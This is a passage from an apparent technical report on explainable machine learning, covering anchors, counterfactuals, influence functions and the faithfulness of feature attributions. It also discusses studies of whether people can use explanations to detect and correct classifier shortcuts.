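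With fifty patches, there are far too many rules to try them all. The search starts from the empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates in each round. Since it can only estimate precision from samples, it concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank, and accepts a rule once it is 95% confident that the precision meets the threshold. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

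For a model that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor was a FICO score (a US credit score) of 649 or less. An applicant can dispute that condition by arguing that her income should also count when her credit score is low. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, one anchor's conditions included "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. Here the user accepts that the rule describes the model but objects to the model following it. In the wolf example, a user could answer the snow rule with a counterexample, such as a picture of a husky in the snow.

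But an anchor is a sufficient condition, not always a necessary one. "If there is snow, then 'wolf'" doesn't specify what the classifier predicts without snow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people respect this limit by asking 26 students to predict a model's answers on new cases, or to abstain if they were unsure. After one explanation of a model that predicts people's incomes, students shown an anchor made predictions for only 43% of the cases, and all of those predictions were correct. Students shown a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of the cases, and 68% of those were correct. After two explanations, accuracy was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On the re-arrest model, accuracy was 98% with either method after one explanation, but after two it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Anchors seem to make people more careful about where an explanation applies, though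 the gain in accuracy was uneven and the study was small.

Near the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any change flips the answer, an anchor becomes long and nearly useless. The income model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. The precision also holds only for the artificial copies. For photographs, these are unrealistic composites, because the program pastes another picture over every patch outside the rule. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) points out that the heuristic search may also return a rule with more conditions than necessary. If it returned "animal and snow" for the first classifier, a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier needs the animal.

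*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which adds rules for the opposite outcome. A genetic algorithm generates artificial cases similar to the input, half meant to get the same answer from the classifier and half a different one, and LORE fits a small decision tree to them. The input's path through the tree is the rule. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the rule is "age 25 or under, no job, amount above 5,000: deny". The nearest paths that end in "grant" give the counterfactual rules: being over 25 and asking for no more than 5,000, or having a job as a clerk and owning a car. These rules describe the tree, which only imitates the classifier, so an applicant who disputes the age limit may be disputing a condition that the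 classifier does not apply.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan, and with £45,000 she would have. (This use of "counterfactual" has nothing to do with the counterexamples that some programs add to the training data.) To find the change, they solve

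$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises straying from the original. The program minimises the sum for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. It is much like training in reverse, since the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

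For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies in the data. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Sums of absolute differences also tend to favour solutions that change few features, which are easier to read.

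Suppose that a lender grants a loan if income minus 1.5 times existing debt is at least £30,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 falls £15,000 short. She would get the loan if she earned £45,000, if she paid off the whole debt, or if she earned £36,000 and owed £4,000. These are three of infinitely many valid counterfactuals, because every point on the far side of the decision boundary is one. The program reports the closest, measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding the results. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the three distances are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.1, so the program reports the higher income. If debts vary twice as much in the data, the distance for paying off the debt falls to 1.25, and the program reports that instead, although neither the lender's formula nor the applicant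 has changed.

The choice of distance can drastically change the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one student's counterfactual raised the grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the distance above, no student's grade average changed. For complicated models, the search can also find different counterfactuals depending on its random starting point. Wachter and colleagues use this to offer people several diverse counterfactuals, because the closest one may involve something that a person cannot change.

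An applicant can object that the change a counterfactual proposes is infeasible or that it is unacceptable, and the two objections call for different repairs. An applicant who says "I cannot earn £15,000 more" is disputing feasibility. This gives no reason to think that the lender's model is wrong, and the remedy is a better search for counterfactuals. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes methods that add constraints to the optimisation so that a person can act on the proposed changes. If the applicant says "My race should make no difference", the objection is to the acceptability of the change, and that is a complaint about the model. The law-school network gave rise to this complaint because the counterfactuals for black students included becoming white.

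The same network's counterfactuals for white students never mentioned race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. For the wolf in the snow, the counterfactual "without the snow, the answer would have been 'husky'" reveals the shortcut, but a user who got a different valid counterfactual might never find out about it. With photographs, the smallest change in pixel values that flips the answer may also be too slight for the user to see.

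### Influential training examples

The methods so far take the trained classifier as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask instead which training examples were responsible for a prediction. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the classifier and see how the prediction changes, but this requires one training run per example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate this change without retraining.

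Imagine giving one training example $z$ slightly more weight in the average loss. The best-fitting model weights then shift slightly, and calculus gives the direction and rate of the shift. Removing $z$ from $n$ examples amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so one can multiply the rate by that amount and work out how the shift affects the loss on the new input $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$\text{change in loss}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

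The gradients $\nabla L$ are with respect to the model's weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The more sharply this loss curves in a given direction, the less removing $z$ shifts the weights that way. If the estimate is positive, $z$ helped the prediction, since the loss would rise without it.

Take a classifier with a single weight, on the snow, and twenty training photographs: ten wolves in the snow, eight huskies without snow and two huskies in the snow. After training, it gives a new wolf in the snow a 0.9 probability of "wolf", which is a loss of 0.105. In this case it is easy to check the estimates against actual retraining:

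| Removed from the training data | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One wolf in the snow | +0.0056 | +0.0059 |
| One husky in the snow | −0.050 | −0.051 |
| All ten wolves in the snow | +0.056 | +0.118 |

A husky in the snow has nine times the influence of a wolf in the snow because the classifier misclassifies the husky, and examples with a high loss have large gradients. The husky's influence is also negative, so a ranking would list it as harmful to this prediction. But the two husky photographs are the only ones that reduce the classifier's reliance on snow, so a user who deleted them as harmful would increase that reliance.

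The estimate for the ten wolves together is less than half the true effect. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can shift the weights too far for this kind of approximation, and they propose a more accurate formula. This error matters for shortcuts because they usually come from many similar examples.

**Computation.** The Hessian has one row and one column for each weight. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million weights, that is about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix by iteratively approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient, and they reuse the result for every training example. The method still requires computing a gradient for each training example, which takes access to the training data and the model's internals.

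**Fragility.** The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that this minimum is unique. Deep networks usually satisfy neither assumption. Even the two-cue wolf classifier from the first section has no unique minimum, because its loss depends only on $u+v$ and stays the same when weight shifts from snow to animal. The Hessian $H$ then has no inverse, and the formula is undefined. In practice, researchers use damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. This makes the calculation possible but also affects its result.

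Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network with about 2,600 weights that had not finished training. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports much less accurate estimates for larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.87 for a similar small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images. The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the test image and on how strongly training penalised large weights.

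The comparison may be partly to blame. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little longer on the *same* data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that in neural networks the estimates accurately predict something else, roughly what happens if one adjusts the trained network to fit one example better or worse while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to what they were. If so, the calculation is valid, but a user who reads "without this photograph, the classifier would have answered differently" would still be misled.

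A user who sees an influential training example can dispute its label or its relevance. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails and simulated a reviewer who checked the most influential emails first. This repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or in order of their loss. Relevance is harder to judge than label errors. When they traced an image network's correct classification of a fish, some of the most helpful training images showed dogs. A user might well dismiss those as irrelevant, although a classifier that has to separate dogs from fish can learn from both. In another experiment, they removed twenty children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many other children, and for one of these errors the four had 30 to 40 times the influence of any other patient. A doctor could accept every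 label and still object that four children are a poor basis for judging the rest.

### What each form lets a user dispute

Teso and colleagues list training methods that accept feedback on attributions, rules or training examples, and others whose explanations refer to concepts. With any of these methods, the feedback a user can give depends on what the explanation claims.

| Form | Claim | Possible objection |
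|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | This part of the input contributed this much to the score. | "The snow should not count." |
| Rule | If this condition holds, the answer almost always stays the same. | "Snow is not enough to make it a wolf." |
| Counterfactual | With this change to the input, the answer would have been different. | "I cannot make that change", or "that change should not matter." |
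| Influential training example | Without this example, the loss on this prediction would have changed by about this much. | "That label is wrong", or "that case has no bearing on this one." |

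## Faithfulness, and what explanations reveal about a model

Each of these objections assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. A user who says "the snow should not count" believes the classifier is using the snow. If it isn't, her correction targets an artefact of the explanation method, and retraining on it at best wastes her time. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the classifier depends on the snow but the explanation outlines the animal, she sees a correct label with a sensible reason, so she corrects nothing and the fault stays in the model.

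Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback wastes annotators' effort and can make the model worse. They list principles for this kind of interaction, taken from Kulesza and colleagues. Explanations should be sound, which would rule out the artefact, and as complete as possible, which would rule out the hidden fault. They should also not overwhelm the user. Teso and colleagues concede that these principles are in tension. For example, an outline of three or four patches is easy to read because it is incomplete.

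### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on (some papers call this fidelity). It is *plausible* to the extent that it matches the reasons a person would give. It is *stable* if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the program runs again or the photograph changes imperceptibly.

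An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Take the classifier that uses only the snow, and a photograph of a wolf with three patches of snow, any one of which is enough for the answer "wolf". Here are three (deliberately silly) explanation programs:

| Program | Faithful | Plausible | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the snow patches at random and reports that this patch alone is enough for "wolf" | Yes | No | No |
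| Outlines either the animal's head or its tail, at random | No | Yes | No |
| Always outlines the top left corner, which shows sky | No | No | Yes |

A user can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, and its stability by running the program again. Her correction depends on faithfulness, which someone has to check by comparing the explanation with the model. Since she only objects to reasons that look wrong, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the kind most likely to hide a fault in the model.

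Stability is desirable only as far as the model itself is stable. If a tiny change to the photograph flips the classifier's answer, a faithful explanation may have to change as well. The trouble is that explanations can change when the answer does not. Suppose that the score for "wolf" depends on some feature $x$ as

$$f(x)=0.9+0.001\sin(1000x)$$

If the score for "wolf" is $\sin(1000x)/1000$, no change in the feature $x$ can move it by more than 0.002. But its derivative is $\cos(1000x)$, which a change in $x$ of about 0.003 can turn from 1 into −1. A gradient explanation would then show the feature counting strongly for "wolf" at one point and strongly against it at another point nearby. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) measures this fragility as the largest change in the gradient within a small distance of the input, and reports extreme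 values even for small convolutional networks trained without regularisation. Someone can also exploit this fragility to manipulate an explanation, by altering the input imperceptibly so that the gradient changes but the prediction does not.

### Two cues, either of which is enough

Even faithful explanations can leave a user unsure what to correct. Suppose a classifier outputs 1, for "wolf", when a photograph has the animal's shape or snow, and 0 when it has neither. If a photograph has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one part at a time gives each a score of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever part is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders.

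A user who sees two zeros has no reason to object to anything, and might conclude that the classifier ignores both parts. That would be a mistake, because snow alone is enough for it to answer "wolf". Yet the zeros are accurate, since neither part is necessary as long as the other is there. If she sees 0.5 for each, she can cross out the snow and leave the animal, which is the right correction. She still wouldn't know what is wrong with the classifier, because a different one, which outputs 1 only when both parts are present, has the same Shapley values:

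| Classifier outputs 1 for | Drop from removing either part | Shapley value of either part | Wolf without snow | Husky in the snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or snow | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Animal and snow | 1 | 0.5 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (right) |

Crossing out the snow gives both classifiers the same feedback, even though the "or" classifier wrongly treats snow as sufficient and the "and" classifier wrongly treats it as necessary. The user could tell these two faults apart if she could see the drops next to the Shapley values.

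What she should correct also depends on what the cues are. If they were the wolf's two ears, 0.5 for each would require no correction. If they were snow and a photographer's watermark, she should cross out both, since a classifier that stopped using one could still rely on the other. The display with two zeros would prompt neither response.

Redundant cues can also make explanations change from one training run to the next. As the first wolf example showed, a snow-only model and an animal-only model can fit the same photographs equally well. A faithful ranking puts the snow first for the snow-only model and the animal first for the other, so retraining on the same data could reverse it. A ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two cues unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility*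 (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. The four-line proof requires only that equally good models can have different feature rankings, which statisticians call the Rashomon property. So a user's complaint about the snow may not apply to the next model trained on the same photographs.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

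Nobody can write down the correct explanation of a deep network's prediction, so a proposed explanation can't be checked against it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead removes what the network has learned and tests whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network had learned.

They ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels has memorised its training data and does no better than guessing on new images. They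 tested the Inception network on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the input, failed because its maps did not change, however much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. A user who approved of a map from either of these two methods would have approved of the same map for an untrained network.

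With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a junco in a photograph was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The shape persists because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, which is zero for black pixels if the baseline is black. For a white digit on a black background, even a random gradient therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit.

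Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Edges often coincide with the object a person would point to, so someone who sees a wolf's outline highlighted may well conclude that the classifier has found the wolf. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. In this report's terms, the edge detector's output is plausible and perfectly stable but not at all faithful.

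The tests can rule out a method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is faithful. A program that coloured the pixels according to an arbitrary function of the network's weights would pass both, because its pictures would change whenever the weights did. Plain gradients also pass, yet they can give the snow an attribution near zero when the snow is what makes the classifier very confident.

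### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their daily work at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. Instead, they compared which features came top (21 people), whether each counted for or against the prediction (19), and the order of the top features (18).

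Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same rank. If one method lists snow, ears and muzzle, and another lists snow, muzzle and sky, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3, because only snow has the same rank in both. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across model and data types. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

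Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, since the methods may measure different things, as they did for the redundant cues. The finding about people is more worrying for feedback. If a data scientist picks an explanation because she likes the method, whether she corrects the model may depend on that preference. An ordinary user would probably see only one explanation and never learn that another method gave a different one.

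Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful to the model, because two methods that both multiply by the input can agree on a digit-shaped map even for a network with random weights. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, and treats explanations as one signal among several in debugging. Such training would spare users some contradictory explanations, but it doesn't establish that the explanation the methods agree on is correct.

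### What an attribution cannot settle

A user who objects to the snow wants to know whether the classifier responds to it. It seems natural to read this off the attribution, with a large number meaning yes and zero meaning no. Suppose that a photograph's only feature is the share of the frame that snow covers, that it is 50% in this photograph, and that the baseline is a picture without snow. Here are three classifiers:

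| Classifier | Score with no snow | 40% snow | 50% (the photograph) | 60% snow | Attribution of the snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Falling | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients must both give 0.7 in every row, because the attributions have to sum to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, and snow is the only feature. Yet a little more snow would raise the first score, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. The attribution can also change while the scores between 40% and 60% snow stay the same. This would happen if the flat classifier scored 0.8 for a picture with no snow, which would make its attribution 0.

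*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods that have this additivity, which the paper calls completeness, and are also *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would have received alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

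The theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test. She looks at the attribution and decides, by whatever rule she likes, between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, say that it ignores small changes in the snow or that it responds to them. Specificity is her chance of being right about a model that ignores the snow, and sensitivity is her chance of being right about one that responds to it, in each case for the model on which her rule does worst. The result is

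$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

She could reach 1 by tossing a coin and never looking at the attribution.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary on either side of its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption. As in the snow table, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value.

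Trained models may behave better than the worst case over all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For twenty test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, the features in the image experiments were single pixels, which no user would dispute individually. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these image results do not directly show how well attributions work for a whole patch of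 snow.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, or to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for the effect of sufficiently small changes. In the snow table, the attribution of 0.7 is still exactly how far the score would fall if all the snow disappeared. With several features, an attribution can fail to measure even this effect, as the redundant cues show.

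Someone who can state her question precisely can also skip the attribution and query the model. Suppose that the score can't change faster than the feature does, and she wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the score by 1% or more. In the formula that Bilodeau and colleagues derive, $n$ random queries detect this with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n=1-0.6^n$$

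which is 92% after five queries, with no false alarms. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to get above 90%. This is feasible for a program, but someone has to think of the watermark first.

### Whether people find shortcuts

The experiment with wolves and huskies is the best-known evidence that people can use explanations to find a classifier's shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed their subjects ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Two were wrong: it had called a husky in the snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At this point, more than a third of the subjects trusted the classifier. A little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using, although everyone also speculated about other patterns. Their trust dropped substantially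 after they saw the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

The conditions were favourable, however. Snow was easy to see in the photographs and easy to name, and the two mistakes strongly suggested that it was the cause, so nearly half the subjects suspected it before they saw any explanation. The subjects also judged only a bad classifier, so the results cannot show how often the explanations would have turned people against a good one.

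In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the user does not know what to look for. They added a shortcut (a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class in each of three datasets: hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the marked class, and as normal if none of the three shortcuts switched more than 10%.

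They first compared saliency maps by computer, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For bone-age networks that relied on the tag, the maps of tagged X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A user who saw one of these maps would probably notice the problem. For the blurred background, the scores were 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps were little help even to someone who knew about the blur.

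The maps of *normal* networks are more awkward. When the X-ray had a tag that the network did not use, the network's map still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the tag-only map. A conscientious user would cross out the tag and so correct a fault that the network didn't have.

A user who sees only X-rays without a tag has to notice something odd about their maps, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here. Their figures are not easy to interpret. For three of the four methods, the maps from networks that relied on a shortcut and those from normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But a user has just one network and can't know what the maps of a sound one would have looked like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It offers a measure for comparing every type of explanation and argues that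 some types may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, although a person would still have to recognise the information in them.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible shortcuts and others had not. These are the median ratings:

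| What participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the shortcut classifier, since its median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Some explanations may still have had an effect. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. With influential training examples, the two classifiers got the same rating. But correcting a classifier requires being able to say what is wrong with it, which takes much more than being slightly warier of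 it.

When a warning was given, only the concept scores lowered the median to 2. These scores came from TCAV, a method in which the user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the program measures how strongly the prediction of a class depends on it. The user therefore has to suspect that a concept matters before she can test for it.

The two experiments don't really contradict each other. Explanations seem to help people confirm that a classifier uses a visible cue they already suspect, and Adebayo and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their computer comparisons. They add that the user has to look at an input that contains the cue, and at the explanation for the class the cue favours. In a feedback loop, whether this happens depends partly on luck. If 5% of X-rays carry the tag and a doctor reviews twenty chosen at random, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least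 one tagged X-ray, and she then has to realise that the tag matters.

### Asking a narrower question

People who still find explanations useful can reply that the failures come from asking too much of them. An explanation that can't reveal every fault in a model may still be adequate for answering one specific question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly urge practitioners to define the task concretely before choosing a method. The guidance from Adebayo and colleagues on confirming a suspected tag addresses a specific question of this kind.

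Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) test the reply in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They ask whether an image classifier relies on features linked to an attribute such as the patient's sex. Their method, OSCAR, needs two networks besides the classifier being tested. One learns the same task from data in which the label is about equally common in both sexes, and the other learns to predict sex. OSCAR computes attribution maps for all three networks on a set of test images and divides the images into regions. It then ranks the regions in each image by average attribution and takes each region's median rank across the set.

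If the suspect classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking of regions should resemble that of the network that predicts sex. For example, suppose the network that predicts sex ranks four regions 2, 1, 3, 4. A suspect classifier that ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 has a rank correlation of 0.8 with that network, while a balanced classifier that ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2 has a correlation of −0.6. Pooling also partly solves the stability problem, because a patch highlighted by chance in one image has little effect on a median over hundreds of images.

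Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities (hair colour), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease). They report that the correlations were stable across training runs and ways of dividing the image, and varied with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the implicated regions at test time also narrowed the performance gap for the worst-served group.

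This supports the reply, within limits. The evidence is correlational, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge, and two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Hair, for example, matters for judging hair colour but also helps to predict sex. The method needs a record of each patient's sex, enough data to train the balanced network, and somebody to suspect that the original network uses sex. But nobody has to see the cue, which is an advantage over showing maps to people. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it, so a radiologist looking at an ordinary map of such a scan might not realise that anything needed correcting.

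## What users say in response to an explanation

A user who notices a bad reason can respond in several ways, and only some of them require changing the model. Suppose an applicant learns that a higher income would have got her the loan. She might ask whether a smaller debt would have been enough, which another explanation of the same model could answer. Or she might object that her age should have made no difference, and meeting that objection would require changing the model.

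*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) counts a system as interactive if it allows either kind of response. It uses the term *correctability* only for a person's ability to adapt the system in a targeted way, by relabelling data or constraining how the model learns. A program that its makers call interactive may therefore not let users correct anything.

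### Changing only the explanation

REASONX, the tool by State and colleagues, lets users explore explanations. It works on a decision tree, which may be the model itself or a surrogate for a black-box classifier. Each path through the tree is a list of inequalities. The user can add her own inequalities, withdraw them, ask for the closest case that satisfies them all, or limit the answer to the features that interest her.

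In one demonstration, the tree puts an input with a first feature of 1100 and a second feature of 661 in class 0. The user asks which inputs the tree would put in class 1 with a confidence of at least 0.8, and gets two regions:

- feature 1 is at most 1043.5 and feature 2 is at most −55.5;
- feature 1 is above 466 but at most 1004, and feature 2 is above −55.5.

She then requires feature 2 to stay at 661. Only the second region contains such inputs, so the answer shrinks to a line on which feature 1 runs from 466 to 1004. Next she replaces that constraint with one that keeps feature 1 at 1100. Neither region reaches 1100, so the program returns "No answer". She learns that changing feature 2 alone will not get her into class 1 with that confidence, but the dialogue does not change the tree.

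A constraint can also hide a fault. In another demonstration, on income data, State and colleagues require the contrasting cases to have the same race and sex as the original. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what she could do differently. But a user might add the same constraint because she thinks race should not matter. The contrasting cases will then never differ from hers in race, even if the tree uses race, and she may wrongly think she has fixed the tree.

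### Changing the model

The responses meant to change the model differ in what they specify and in what they leave for somebody else to decide:

| Response | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | "This is a husky." | Which cue misled the classifier |
| Mark a feature irrelevant | "Ignore the snow." | What the classifier should use instead |
| Add a missing feature | "Age should count too." | How much it should count, and in which direction |
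| Change a weight or its sign | "Being married counts for too much." | How much would be right |
| Edit a rule | Delete "age 25 or under" from a rule for refusing loans | What should happen to the cases that the old rule did not cover |
| Give a reason in words | "Long hours matter less in farming." | Which features and numbers the reason refers to |

The comments about age, marriage and farming paraphrase what participants wrote in a study reported in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020).

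Users can easily make mistakes when they edit a rule. An applicant who thinks age should not count might delete the age condition from the LORE rule for refusing loans. She probably wants fewer refusals, but a rule with fewer conditions applies to more people, so the edited rule also refuses people over 25 who have no job and ask for more than 5,000.

Changing a weight is simplest when the weight is part of the model. This was the case in EluciDebug, the email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues, where users could add words, remove them and adjust their weights. Such systems relied on simple models like naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. To decide whether a message is about hockey or baseball, naive Bayes calculates

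$$\frac{P(\text{hockey}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{baseball}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{P(\text{hockey})}{P(\text{baseball})}\prod_{w}\frac{P(w\mid\text{hockey})}{P(w\mid\text{baseball})}$$

where $w$ runs over the words in the message. Suppose that both topics are equally common, that "ice" is three times as common in hockey messages, and that "pitch" is six times as common in baseball messages. For a message with both words, the odds of hockey are 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which is a probability of 0.33. If the user removes "pitch", the odds become 3 and the probability 0.75. If she only halves its weight, meaning the logarithm of its ratio, the probability becomes 0.55. Either change takes effect at once, without any retraining.

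It is less clear whether such edits make a classifier more accurate. Ghai and colleagues describe the results for EluciDebug and similar systems as mixed, but they see a consensus that people need fewer actions than with labels to reach about the same performance, and that the resulting models can fit one person's needs better. Nearly all these systems classified text, and a layperson can name telling words without help but would find it much harder to rank the columns in a table of job applicants.

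### When the label and the reason come apart

In the loop that Teso and Kersting propose, the user does not need to respond if the label and the reason are both right. But she also does not respond if she is tired or did not look at the explanation, and a program cannot distinguish these cases from approval.

When the label is wrong, the user only has to correct the label. So if the classifier calls a husky in the snow a wolf and the explanation outlines the snow, her objection to the snow goes unrecorded. That seems wasteful, because she is probably most inclined to look for the cause of a mistake when she can see that the classifier has made one.

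If only the reason is wrong, their program CAIPI records her correction as the set

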